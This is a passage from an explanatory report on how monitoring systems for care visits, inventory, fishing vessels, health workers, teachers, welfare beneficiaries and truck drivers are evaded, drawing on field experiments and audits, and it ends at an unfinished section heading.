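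Texas has a similar rule requiring a minimum "usage score". The state's health and human services commission (Texas HHS, 2022) says payers monitor both visits agencies type in and visits the system rejects. It also lists separate reviews of landline numbers and free-text explanations. These reviews address two weaknesses auditors found in Colorado, where carers can call in on mobile phones and agencies can write anything in the notes.

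In the first quarter of fiscal year 2022, during a grace period for the reviews, 825 of Superior HealthPlan's 968 agencies (85%) met the standard. In the last quarter, after the grace period had ended, 867 of 1,020 (also 85%) met it. The end of the grace period made no visible difference at this plan, though one year may be too short to judge.

Colorado rejected HHS OIG's recommendation to limit manual entries, arguing that federal law permits them and that rigid caps could disrupt clients' access to care. The objection is serious where mobile coverage is poor, because an agency could meet a cap by dropping clients in remote areas. HHS OIG agreed that manual entries are permissible, but replied that the state's monitoring had not stopped agencies from relying on them for most or all of some clients' visits. A state could address both concerns by allowing manual entries and phoning a random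 sample of the clients whose visits were entered that way. Agencies would then gain little by disguising manual entries, and serving remote clients would not count against them.

### Counting the stock

Shops can check their stock records against a physical count, a second source that is harder to dispute. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), DeHoratius and Raman compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one large retailer with physical counts and found that the recorded quantity was wrong in 65% of them.

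Theft could explain some missing goods, but not a shelf that holds more items than are recorded. Suppose a customer buys three pots of yoghurt in different flavours at the same price, and the cashier scans the strawberry one three times. The customer pays the right amount, and the system's total number of pots is correct. But the strawberry record is two too low, and the records for the other two flavours are each one too high. Nurses who scanned one package several times created the same kind of error.

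A physical count shows how far a record has drifted since the last count, but not when the errors happened or who caused them. Errors can also cancel out. If a supplier delivers two extra pots without recording them and somebody steals two, the count will still match the record.

### Ships without a public signal

Satellite images can serve as a second source for checking ship tracking records. Many ships broadcast their identity and position over the automatic identification system (AIS), which is used to avoid collisions and can be followed by anyone with a receiver. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (*Nature*, 2024), Paolo and colleagues used software to find vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and compared their positions with AIS signals. They estimated that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking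 data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

Most of these vessels may not have been hiding. International rules require AIS on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that travel between countries, but mostly let national governments decide whether fishing vessels must carry it. Some governments also track their fishing fleets through private systems that do not appear in public data. A satellite image can show a vessel where there is no public signal, but it cannot show whether the vessel was exempt, had a broken transmitter or had switched it off.

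*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) searched AIS records from 2017 to 2019 for vessels that stopped transmitting far from shore and later reappeared, and used a model to separate deliberate gaps from poor reception. It identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of vessels switching off AIS, which hid up to 6% of fishing vessel activity in the waters studied. Captains may switch off to fish illegally, but also to hide a good fishing ground from competitors or to avoid pirates.

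The two percentages suggest that vessels outside the public system account for much more of the missing activity than vessels that leave it temporarily. They measure different things, though, so subtracting one from the other would not give the number of exempt vessels. The two groups also have to be detected differently. An analyst can find a vessel that switches off by the gap in its track, but a vessel that never transmits has no track, so finding it takes another source, such as a satellite image.

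### Events missing from both records

Comparing two records cannot reveal events missing from both, but under a strong assumption it can give an estimate of how many there are. Suppose that phones record some of the visits carers make and clients note some of them in diaries. If 480 visits appear in both, 320 only in the phone records and 120 only in the diaries, the estimated number missing from both is

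(320 × 120) / 480 = 80.

The phones recorded 480 of the 600 visits in the diaries, or 80%. They also recorded 320 visits that clients did not write down. If those 320 are also 80% of the visits missing from the diaries, another 80 visits appear in neither source, and the estimated total is 1,000 (600 + 320 + 80).

This works only if the two records miss visits independently, and often they do not. A confused client may be unable to keep a diary, and a carer may be more careless about checking in when nobody is likely to notice. The true number missing from both could then be 300 instead of 80, without changing any of the three counts. Similarly, a small wooden boat may carry no transmitter and be too small to show up on a satellite image. At Toamasina, GasyNet's daily comparison could not have found smuggled goods that nobody declared.

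In home care, the most serious omission may not appear in either the visit record or the payment record. If a carer fails to come and the agency does not bill, the two records agree even though the client goes without care. A schedule of planned visits can expose the missed visit. Colorado's system includes a "no show" alert, but such alerts work only if planned visits are entered in the system. In Kansas, HHS OIG recommended that the state either require agencies to use the scheduling function or remove the alert that depended on it.

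## Field experiments with attendance monitoring in public services

Field experiments leave some workplaces unmonitored for comparison, so they can show how staff behave without monitoring. An audit can show that a record is wrong, but it can't make this comparison. In three experiments on absenteeism among nurses, doctors and teachers in India, the researchers also sent people on unannounced visits to see who was at work, so they could measure attendance without relying on a device whose records staff had a reason to falsify.

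### Nurses and time stamps in Rajasthan

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studied nurses in Rajasthan's Udaipur district. The smallest government clinics there, called subcentres, provide first aid, malaria treatment and care before and after birth. They are supposed to open six days a week, but in a 2003 survey with weekly visits, they were closed 56% of the time. The nurse was on duty elsewhere nearby in only 12% of those cases.

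Seva Mandir, a local non-profit organisation, agreed with the government to record nurses' attendance, and the researchers ran two experiments. The first compared 33 randomly selected one-nurse centres, which Seva Mandir monitored on Mondays, with 39 others. The district had told every nurse to be at her centre on Mondays, with no meetings or field visits. The second compared 16 randomly selected two-nurse centres, where Seva Mandir monitored the second nurse three days a week, with 12 others. The second nurses had yearly contracts, while the regular nurses had tenure.

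Each monitored nurse had a password-protected machine, locked in a case, that stamped the date and time. She had to stamp and sign a wall-mounted register at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. Seva Mandir collected the registers every month, counted the absences and sent the results to the larger health centre that supervised and paid the nurse. From February 2006, a nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month was supposed to lose pay for each recorded absence, and to be suspended if this happened in a second month.

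The unannounced visits show a strong start and a collapse.

| Nurses and days | Attendance early on | Attendance by July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| One-nurse centres, monitored Mondays | 60% (October 2006) | About 25% |
| One-nurse centres, comparison Mondays | Under 30% (October 2006) | About 35% |
| Two-nurse centres, monitored days | Over 60% (May 2006) | About 30% |
| Two-nurse centres, comparison nurses | About 40% (first visits) | Just over 30% |

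At the one-nurse centres, attendance on monitored Mondays began to fall in November 2006. It had averaged 59% from May to October, compared with 30% at the comparison centres. From November to June, it averaged 43% in both groups. At the two-nurse centres, the comparison nurses' attendance also fell, to 20% in January 2007, before partly recovering. Some of that change was probably seasonal.

The early gain is less certain than those averages suggest. Nobody visited the comparison centres before September 2006, and few visits took place that month, so the comparison figure for the first six months comes mostly from October. After adjusting for the day of the week, Banerjee and colleagues put the early difference at 27.9 percentage points. They call it significant at the 5% level, but with their reported standard error of 14.8 points it falls just short. The evidence from the visits is clearer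 for the end of the experiment, when monitored nurses were at work no more often than the others.

Monitoring also made little visible difference to the number of patients. Visitors found an average of fewer than one patient at an open centre, whether or not Seva Mandir was monitoring the nurse. People may have given up on the public clinics long before, or the improvement may have been too brief for them to notice.

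### Exempt days and broken machines

Seva Mandir's records for the second nurses show how the penalty stopped working. In February 2006, these nurses were present all day on about 50% of monitored days and for half the day on 5%. They were absent on almost 20%, on casual leave on 5% and excused on about 17%, and they reported a machine problem on 3%. Over the following months, the share of days present fell, as it did in the unannounced visits, but the share recorded as absent did not rise. Increases in exempt days and machine problems accounted for the decline. The records for the single nurses followed the same pattern, even though Mondays were supposed to be free of outside duties.

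An exempt day counted as a day present because nurses had duties elsewhere, such as immunisation campaigns, surveys and official meetings. The nurse wrote the reason in the register, and her supervisors were supposed to confirm it.

Nurses lost pay only if they missed more than half of their monitored days, so a few exemptions could cancel the whole penalty. Suppose Seva Mandir monitors a nurse on 12 days in a month and she misses eight of them, or 67%. She should lose eight days' pay. If her supervisor accepts two of those absences as survey work, she has six days present and six absent, and she loses nothing. A nurse who worked alone at her center and was monitored only on Mondays needed only one exemption to avoid the penalty if she came on one Monday out of four.

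Banerjee and colleagues tried to find out whether the extra duties were real. They asked the administration for its list of exempt days, but the central office didn't keep one and the supervisors would not share theirs. The researchers found that the number of official meetings had not gone up. The increase was in surveys, immunisation work and other field activities, where nobody could check. Some excuses that the head of the district health administration had ruled out also reappeared, such as "case mobilization", a euphemism for encouraging people to be sterilised.

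Either the supervisors were giving nurses excuses, or the nurses were inventing them and the supervisors were accepting them. Either way, the nurses could not have kept this up without their supervisors. Seva Mandir sent graphs showing the rise in exempt days to the supervisors' own superior, the district's chief medical officer. The rise was therefore visible in the records, unlike the false visits that a home-care agency can hide by entering them manually.

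A broken machine let a nurse avoid monitoring with less cooperation from her superiors. A nurse whose machine failed had to phone Seva Mandir within 24 hours, and then did not have to stamp her attendance until somebody repaired or replaced it. The repairer had to meet her at the subcentre, so she could remain unmonitored by staying away. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told Seva Mandir outright that they would do this. From September 2007, a nurse had to take a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

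Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials disabled a scheme their own administration had announced because they faced pressure from two sides. The idea seems to have come from the head of the district, whom they could not easily refuse, but they were the ones who had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme would have been embarrassing, since it asked nurses to turn up only half the time. Granting exemptions let officials comply on paper and left the head of the district with no broken rule to punish. This is the researchers' interpretation of the officials' motives, and it fits the records, but the experiment did not test it.

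### Fingerprints in Karnataka

Udaipur's scheme depended on an outside organisation and a penalty created for the purpose, so it might have failed because officials lacked commitment. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) followed a scheme that a state government itself designed and raised the money for, to enforce its existing attendance rules. Before the scheme began, staff signed a paper register and could fill in missing signatures after several days away.

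The sample was 322 primary health centres in five districts of Karnataka. The researchers randomly selected 140 centres, drawn from within each sub-district, to receive a fingerprint reader connected to a mobile phone. Staff scanned a thumb on arrival and departure, and the phone sent the data to the state capital. After the launch, visitors made seven rounds of unannounced checks between August 2011 and November 2012.

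| Staff | Attendance at comparison centres | Change with fingerprint monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All medical staff | 37.3% | 5.5 points higher |
| Doctors | 30.9% | 1.4 points higher, within the range of chance |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | 7.3 points higher |

Most of the improvement came in the early morning. Between 9 and 10 a.m., medical staff were 16 percentage points more likely to be at work in monitored centres. The difference was small later in the day. Nurses said they had started taking earlier buses. The chance of finding at least one doctor or nurse hardly changed, so the extra attendance was mostly at times when a colleague was already there. The overall effect held steady for about ten months and then seemed to shrink as the pilot wound down.

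The state had planned to deduct unexcused absences from employees' leave, which staff valued because they could exchange unused days for cash, but it never did. The state first had to send the employee a memo and wait for an explanation. A sub-district officer could then deduct casual leave, but only by writing to the doctor, who kept the casual leave records, including the doctor's own. To deduct the more valuable earned leave, the officer had to send another notice, wait for another reply and ask a director in the state capital for approval. A separate department then had to make the deduction. At any stage, a supervisor could accept the excuse or drop the matter.

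Staff could also get around the monitoring through exemptions. A doctor could approve up to five days a month of his own work outside the centre, a limit the state had raised from three while designing the programme. Any further days needed the sub-district officer's approval. The state repeatedly told these officers that approval should be rare, but they approved almost every request. Dhaliwal and Hanna calculate that a doctor who used all five days of outside work and took two days' leave every month should still have been present 77% of the time, more than twice the actual rate.

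The sub-district officers expected doctors to come about 16 days a month, which differed from the standard in the rules. When asked to rank the centres they supervised, they gave rankings unrelated to attendance. The programme's director reprimanded them three times by video conference. They apologised and promised to act, but attendance did not rise in the days that followed.

State officials had reason to be lenient. A fifth of centres had an unfilled post for a doctor, and private work paid well. Monitored centres also attracted fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists, and ended up with about 3% fewer of them. Strict enforcement could have improved attendance but reduced the number of staff. Officials eventually chose not to extend the programme because they could not, or would not, enforce the penalties.

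Even if the state had wanted to punish absence, it would have struggled to do so fairly. The system was working at only 66% of checks. When it wasn't, the usual reason was a missing, broken or uncharged phone. In 43% of the checks that found a staff member at work, the system had no fingerprint from that person all day. Docking leave automatically from these records would have penalised many people who had turned up. The opposite error was less common. In about 7% of the checks that did not find a staff member, the system credited that person with at least five and a half hours' work. Dhaliwal and Hanna infer that these people had worked outside the centre's official hours.

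Babies born in areas with monitored centres were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have a low birth weight, from a base of 17.7%. Mothers also received more iron and folic acid tablets, plausibly because a pharmacist was there in the morning. The birth-weight result is significant only at the 10% level and relies on mothers' reports, so it needs to be replicated.

In the same areas, mothers paid more for delivery and knew less about the payments the state owed them. More women also gave birth in large or private hospitals, but costs rose even among those who used the local centre. Staff may have compensated for the burden of monitoring by charging patients or keeping the payments owed to them. The monitoring system recorded only when staff arrived and left, so it did not detect any of these changes.

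### Teachers paid by the photograph

Seva Mandir had already tried a stricter arrangement in its own schools. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) describes a test of it in villages in Udaipur, where each school had one room, one teacher and about 20 children, and closed if the teacher stayed at home. Of 120 schools assigned at random, seven closed before the programme was announced, leaving 57 with cameras and 56 for comparison.

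A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, with a camera that printed the date and time. Heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons that set the clock. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

Teachers in the comparison schools received 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. In the camera schools, a teacher received 500 rupees for up to ten valid days in a month, and 50 more for each further day:

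monthly pay = 500 + 50 × (valid days − 10), for more than ten days.

Twenty days therefore earned the usual 1,000 rupees, and 26 days earned 1,300. The nurse in the example above could miss half her monitored days without losing anything, but a teacher who had worked ten days lost 50 rupees for each further day missed, without anyone having to decide whether to impose a penalty.

The researchers visited every school once a month without warning. Over 30 months, teachers were absent at 21% of visits to camera schools and 42% of visits to comparison schools. No teacher with a camera was absent more than half the time, while almost a quarter of the others were. After a year, children's test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools. Teachers who were present were equally likely to be teaching in both groups, so those with cameras do not seem to have worked less hard to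 make up for coming more often.

Comparing the photographs with the visits gives some idea of how much cheating the cameras missed. The researchers had both for 1,337 school days, and the two agreed on 80% of them. On another 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs were not valid, often because they were less than five hours apart. On the remaining 88 days (7%), the photographs were valid but the visitor found the school closed. On 54 of those days, the teacher had been there for both photographs but absent in between. Most of the others had an ordinary explanation, such as a visit after the school had closed for the day.

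The effect on attendance had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 11 by the programme's fourth year. In visits between September 2006 and September 2007, 72% of teachers were present in the camera schools and 61% in the comparison schools. This was still a much better result than that of the nurses' scheme, which lost its entire effect in under a year and a half.

### Why the teachers' scheme lasted

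The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Nurses, Rajasthan | Health centre staff, Karnataka | Teachers, Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kept the record | Seva Mandir | The state government | Seva Mandir |
| Who paid the staff | The government | The government | Seva Mandir |
| What an absence cost | Pay, but only after missing more than half the monitored days | Leave, in theory | 50 rupees for each day missed, after the first ten worked |
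| Who could excuse it | Supervisors at the health centre | Doctors and sub-district officers | Nobody, though holidays, training and reported camera faults counted as work |

Random assignment isolates the effect of each scheme as a whole, compared with carrying on as before, but not the effect of any one feature in this table. To find out whether discretion ruined the nurses' scheme, researchers would have had to let supervisors grant exemptions at some randomly chosen centres and not at others, which nobody did.

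Who kept the records can't fully explain why monitoring worked for the teachers but stopped working for the nurses, because Seva Mandir kept the records for both. Job insecurity may be part of the explanation, since the teachers worked on short contracts and had no powerful union. But the second nurses in Udaipur were on yearly contracts too, and monitoring stopped working for them as it did for their tenured colleagues.

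There is better evidence that pay raised attendance. Duflo and colleagues could not test cameras without bonuses, so they used a feature of the bonus formula. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st working day of a 26-day month could reach ten at most, too few to earn a bonus, and so had no financial reason to come in again that month. The incentive resumed on the first day of the next month, when the count restarted. Teachers in this position became more likely to come to work when the month changed, while those already above ten days, whose incentive stayed about the same, did not. The camera was there both before and after the change, so monitoring alone is unlikely to have caused the increase.

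The researchers used this pattern to build a model of teachers' choices and concluded that pay alone could explain the difference between the two groups of schools. When they set the bonus to zero, the better versions of the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools. The conclusion assumes that the fear of punishment didn't also restart every month, which seems reasonable because Seva Mandir judged teachers on a year or more of attendance and dismissed none of them during the study.

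Karnataka provides a rough test of monitoring without a penalty. Nurses came to work more often although nobody lost any leave, perhaps because they did not want their superiors to see them as delinquent. They may also have expected the penalties the state had announced. Attendance rose by 7.3 points among nurses, technicians and pharmacists, about a third of the 21-point gain that the cameras and bonuses achieved among teachers. Doctors showed no clear response.

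*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind these experiments, concludes that incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over them. The Karnataka study is evidence against so broad a claim, because nurses' attendance there stayed higher for most of the study even though supervisors approved nearly everything. The Udaipur evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A penalty based on the number of unexcused absences can disappear while the rule stays in force if the people who excuse absences gain nothing by refusing. Lipsky expected front-line workers to bend rules, but in both health schemes the people one level above them did much of it.

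The teachers' scheme also had a loophole for broken equipment, as the nurses' did. If a camera failed, Seva Mandir credited the teacher for the day, provided the teacher reported it within 48 hours, and then sent someone with a replacement. The difference may be that Seva Mandir paid the teachers, so it would have lost money and a day of lessons with each false report. When a nurse's machine broke, the health centre that paid her suffered no additional loss.

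### When stricter checks exclude the wrong people

The obvious remedy is to remove the power to make exceptions. The teachers' scheme nearly did this, and its mistakes cost teachers 50 rupees a day. Mistakes are far more serious when a failed check can deny a poor household food.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied reforms in the Indian state of Jharkhand that made people prove their identity biometrically to receive benefits from the country's largest social protection programme. They combined randomised experiments with natural experiments, which use changes that researchers did not control. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

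Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply to the researchers' summary of their findings, argues that the summary wrongly gave the impression that the study had experimental evidence that fingerprint checks reduced the theft of subsidised food. A drop in theft after a reform might have other causes, which would be much less likely if theft fell only in the randomly chosen areas. The objection concerns the claimed gains and doesn't change the number of people who lost benefits.

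The state also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, claiming they belonged to "ghost" beneficiaries who did not exist. According to The Wire, the researchers' sample survey found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. At that rate, counting every deletion as a prevented fraud would greatly overstate the amount of fraud prevented.

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to decide whether to allow manual workarounds. Suppose a shop serves 1,000 eligible households, and each month the fingerprint reader fails for 30 of them because of worn fingers or a bad connection. If the shopkeeper can hand out grain by signature when the reader fails, those 30 get their food, but the shopkeeper can also sign for 20 households that never came and sell their grain. Banning signatures stops the 20 thefts but sends 30 families home with nothing. The software records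 the same failure for a thief who gives up as for an eligible person with worn fingertips, so no one can tell from its records which effect is larger.

Auditors could keep the signatures and visit a random sample of the 50 households recorded as using them, as with typed-in home-care visits. If 20 of the 50 entries were false, a sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one. The visits would take staff time every month, and they work only if the auditors do not answer to the shopkeeper. In a separate review of more than a decade of research on biometric checks in Indian social programmes, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar made five suggestions, the first of which was to build in safeguards.

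### Photographs at rural worksites

India has since used photographs to record attendance on a far larger scale than Seva Mandir did in its schools, in a rural employment programme that guaranteed households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Since January 2023, worksite supervisors across the programme have had to upload time-stamped, geotagged group photographs through an app called the National Mobile Monitoring System.

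In July 2025, the Ministry of Rural Development sent the states a circular about misuse of the app. People had uploaded irrelevant pictures, photographed old photographs instead of the workers, and recorded more workers than their pictures showed. The ministry ordered village councils to check every upload by hand and higher offices to check a sample.

These tricks resemble the warehouse guards' sheet of printed codes, because each upload supplied the time, place and file that the app required. The teachers' photographs were harder to fake in one respect, because someone at Seva Mandir had to look at each pair and count the children before calculating pay. An app can accept a picture of anything unless a person or a program examines it.

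A manual check restores that step, but it matters who does the checking. Village councils carry out much of the programme's work, so an official who had padded the list of workers might also approve the photograph, much as Karnataka's doctors approved their own exemptions. The samples checked by higher offices are more independent. Whoever checks it, a group photograph can show that only 12 people are at a site when the list has 20 names, but it does not easily show whether those 12 are on the list.

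Workers' groups, including the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, had opposed the app since it became compulsory, objecting that a weak signal or a failed upload could cost labourers a day's pay for work they had done. Checking the uploaded photographs closely does not help these workers, because their attendance never reached the system. They need a way to have a missing day added by hand, but a dishonest supervisor could use the same kind of entry to add people who never came.

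In December 2025, India's parliament passed a law to replace the programme with one that guarantees 125 days of work. The law provides for biometric identification and monitoring of worksites by mobile phone. Biometric checks would make it harder to claim pay for someone who was not there, but failures like Jharkhand's could leave people unpaid for work they had already done.

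## Truck drivers before and after electronic logs became compulsory

Unlike the experiments in India, a national law that takes effect on one day usually leaves no unaffected group for comparison. On 18 December 2017, the United States began requiring nearly all long-distance truck drivers to log their hours electronically. Many large carriers had installed electronic logging devices years earlier, so little changed for them that day, and researchers could compare them with the small carriers that had waited.

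### From the logbook to the engine

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since 1937. After ten hours off duty, the driver of a goods truck may normally drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. Loading, meals and waiting count toward the 14 hours. All work, including at the dock, counts toward the weekly limits.

For decades, drivers kept a paper logbook that divided each day into driving, other work, rest in the truck's sleeper berth and time off. An inspector could compare the log with fuel or toll receipts, but the driver wrote every entry. Since 1937, according to Levinson in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have got round the limits on driving hours when those limits stood in the way of making money.

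The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, set out the replacement in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records the time, the truck's position, the distance travelled, and when the engine is running and the truck is moving. Once the truck reaches five miles an hour, the device automatically switches to "driving". When the truck has stood still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver, and if the driver does not respond within a minute, it records work other than driving.

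The driver still logs in and enters whether a stop is work or rest. A driver who spends three hours helping to unload can record that time as time off, and the engine data would not show otherwise. Drivers can correct their records if they add an explanation, and carriers can propose corrections for the driver to accept or refuse. The device keeps the original entry, and nobody may change automatically recorded driving to rest. But drivers can mark a movement as personal use of the truck, or as moving it around a yard, and that movement does not count towards the 11-hour driving limit.

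Some trips and vehicles need no electronic logging device. Kansas Highway Patrol's *ELD Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists as exempt short-haul drivers who use timecards and drivers who keep paper logs on no more than eight days in a 30-day period. Trucks from before model year 2000 are also exempt, which FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) affirms. Like an exempt fishing vessel, an old truck has no electronic record in which a gap could appear. Its driver must still obey the limits on hours and normally keeps a paper log.

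A carrier could buy old trucks to keep using paper logs. Those trucks would break down more often and burn more fuel, which is the cost of using this gap in the earlier model. Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, a summary from the University of Arkansas, suggests research into whether any firms do this.

### Four million inspections

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), the main study of the electronic logging device mandate, analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Eight large carriers that had installed the devices early served as the control group.

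After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen. In 2015, the government predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

CCJ's *Crash rates unchanged by ELDs despite increased HOS compliance, study concludes* (2019) gives weekly averages from the researchers' earlier working paper, which covered the same period. In the table, "before" means up to the start of the mandate, and "after" means from 1 April 2018, when inspectors began to enforce it strictly.

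| Trucks in the fleet | Crashes a week, before | Crashes a week, after | Change in unsafe driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 160 | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly in the three groups with the smallest fleets and fell slightly in the other three. The changes within each row are partly seasonal, because the "before" period covers most of a year and the "after" period only spring and summer. Scott and his colleagues avoided this problem in their MH&L News article, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, by comparing roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018. They found that weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, and fell by a statistically insignificant amount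 among large carriers.

The article also shows how the comparison between carriers works. Owner-operators' unsafe driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356, or by about 43%. Violations at large carriers rose by 6.5%, although the mandate hardly affected them. If owner-operators' violations would also have risen by 6.5% without the mandate, they would have reached

248 × 1.065 = 264 a week.

In this comparison, the mandate accounts for the remaining 92 violations a week, an increase of about 35% over 264. The published study's estimate of 26% is better because it comes from a fuller analysis.

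### Whether the mandate was the cause

The timing of the decline is the best evidence that the electronic log mandate reduced violations of the hours rules. Before the mandate began, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% during the first months of light enforcement and to 6.0% when strict enforcement started. At larger carriers, according to CCJ, the rate fell only from 0.85% to 0.75%. To explain this pattern, a general change in trucking would have had to happen in the same two steps and affect mostly small carriers.

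Inspectors, however, judge hours partly from the log. A driver whose device produces a false log may pass an inspection, so some of the improvement could exist only in the records. Freight prices provide a check that doesn't depend on logs. Before the mandate, carriers drove more when prices were high, in effect stretching their available hours. A study by Miller, Scott and Williams, described in Walton College's *Has the ELD mandate affected trucking prices*, suggests that the mandate curtailed this practice. That would be hard to explain if drivers had changed only what they recorded.

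The evidence that the mandate made driving less safe is weaker. It depends on the assumption that, without the mandate, violations and crashes would have changed by the same proportion at small and large carriers. But 2018 was a boom year for freight, and small carriers depend more on one-off loads, whose prices rise fastest in a boom, so their drivers had more reason to take extra work and hurry. A boom also attracts new owner-operators, who may be less experienced.

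CCJ reports that the working paper did not control for miles driven. In *MH&L News*, the researchers say they adjusted for national freight volumes, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections. These adjustments help, but none measures how far owner-operators drove. If owner-operators drove 10% more miles in 2018 and large carriers did not, that alone could account for most of an 11.6% rise in crashes. The extra miles would less easily explain the whole increase in unsafe driving.

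Steve Bryan of Vigillo, a company that analyses trucking data, disputed the finding on speed. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he says that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He attributed the fall to carriers often buying the logging device as part of a system that also reported speed to the office. This might well slow down drivers who have a boss, but owner-operators have no one in an office checking their speed. The industry-wide total can therefore fall while owner-operators speed more. Bryan did not dispute the findings on crashes.

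An earlier study for the U.S. Department of Transportation was more encouraging. It covered 11 carriers before the mandate and found that trucks with electronic recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile. The sample was skewed towards larger carriers, which had chosen to install the recorders. The reduction was only 5.1% for preventable crashes, which a better-rested driver would be most likely to avoid, so something other than rest, such as the trucks' routes, may explain part of the difference.

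### The regulator's own figures

FMCSA wrote *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) after Congress asked it for an assessment. According to FreightWaves' *DOT: ‘Confounding factors’ hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*, the share of inspections with at least one hours-of-service violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. FMCSA argued that better compliance reduces the risk of crashes caused by fatigue. But it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety, because the hours-of-service rules changed in September 2020, there were exemptions during the pandemic, and a new drug and alcohol database came into use.

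Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* (2023) describes another of the agency's reports from the same year, which put the share of inspections with an hours violation at 7.6% before the 2020 rule change and 8.5% after it. The two reports presumably count different sets of violations. The fall from 1.19% to 0.77% can show a trend in whatever the first report counted, but it doesn't measure how many drivers break the rules.

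*Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, which Heller and Sanner wrote for an association of truckload carriers, rejects the idea that the mandate's overarching goal was to reduce crashes. The mandate clearly succeeded if its purpose was to enforce the hours rules. But those rules exist to prevent tired driving, and the government justified the mandate by forecasting that it would save lives. Compliance improved on the measure that the devices record, but no gain in safety has been demonstrated, and some evidence suggests that safety got worse. Scott and his colleagues call this pattern offence displacement, in which people commit a monitored offence less often and another offence more often.

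### In the cab, the office and the inspection lane

Violation counts don't explain why drivers would make that exchange. For *Data Driven* (2022), Levy studied electronic logging devices through fieldwork at places including trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars. Drivers often took the devices as an insult. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy explains that the devices made drivers feel nobody trusted them to know the right thing to do or to tell the truth. Many told Levy that the industry's real problems were low pay and detention time, the hours drivers spend waiting at a customer's premises.

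Such a wait can lead to speeding, as an invented example shows. A driver starts work at 6:00, reaches a warehouse at 7:00 and waits until 13:00 for the load. The 14-hour limit falls at 20:00, and the destination is 450 miles away. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the trip takes seven and a half hours, and the driver arrives half an hour late. At 65, the driver arrives five minutes before the limit. With a paper log, the driver could have recorded an 11:00 start and driven at the lower speed. That would have been illegal and possibly tiring, but the driver would not have needed to hurry.

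The clock affects rest and parking too. If this driver feels sleepy at 16:00, an hour's nap uses up one of the 14 hours and makes it impossible to arrive in time. A driver who cannot finish the trip has to find somewhere legal to park before 20:00. Stopping early, while spaces are still available, means fewer paid miles, but a driver who keeps going may find every space taken.

Dispatchers, who assign loads from the carrier's office, gained information that only drivers used to have. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* calls the mandate "the backbone for corporate surveillance", because companies could add wider monitoring to the logging devices they had to buy. Levy found that dispatchers used such data to challenge drivers' accounts of road conditions or their own tiredness.

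In its 2023 report, as FreightWaves describes it, FMCSA says drivers credit electronic logs with stopping dispatchers from pushing them to break the hours limits. An FMCSA survey published in 2014, based on interviews with drivers at truck stops, found no support for the claim that electronic logging leads to harassment, but it took place before the mandate and so could not cover drivers who got a device only because the law required one. The logs can help drivers resist pressure from dispatchers in some cases and make it harder in others. A driver who has run out of hours can point to the screen and refuse another load, but an exhausted driver with three legal hours left finds it harder to refuse because the dispatcher can see those hours too.

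The devices also complicated roadside inspections. Inspectors could read any paper log, but electronic logs came in many makes with different screens, and inspectors sometimes needed the driver's help to use them. Before the mandate, Levy found, some inspectors waved through trucks that appeared to have a device, and some drivers advertised devices they did not have. Levy's fieldwork cannot show how many drivers did this, but it does show that inspectors can accept a sign of monitoring in place of the inspection that the monitoring was supposed to support.

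### Devices that falsify the log

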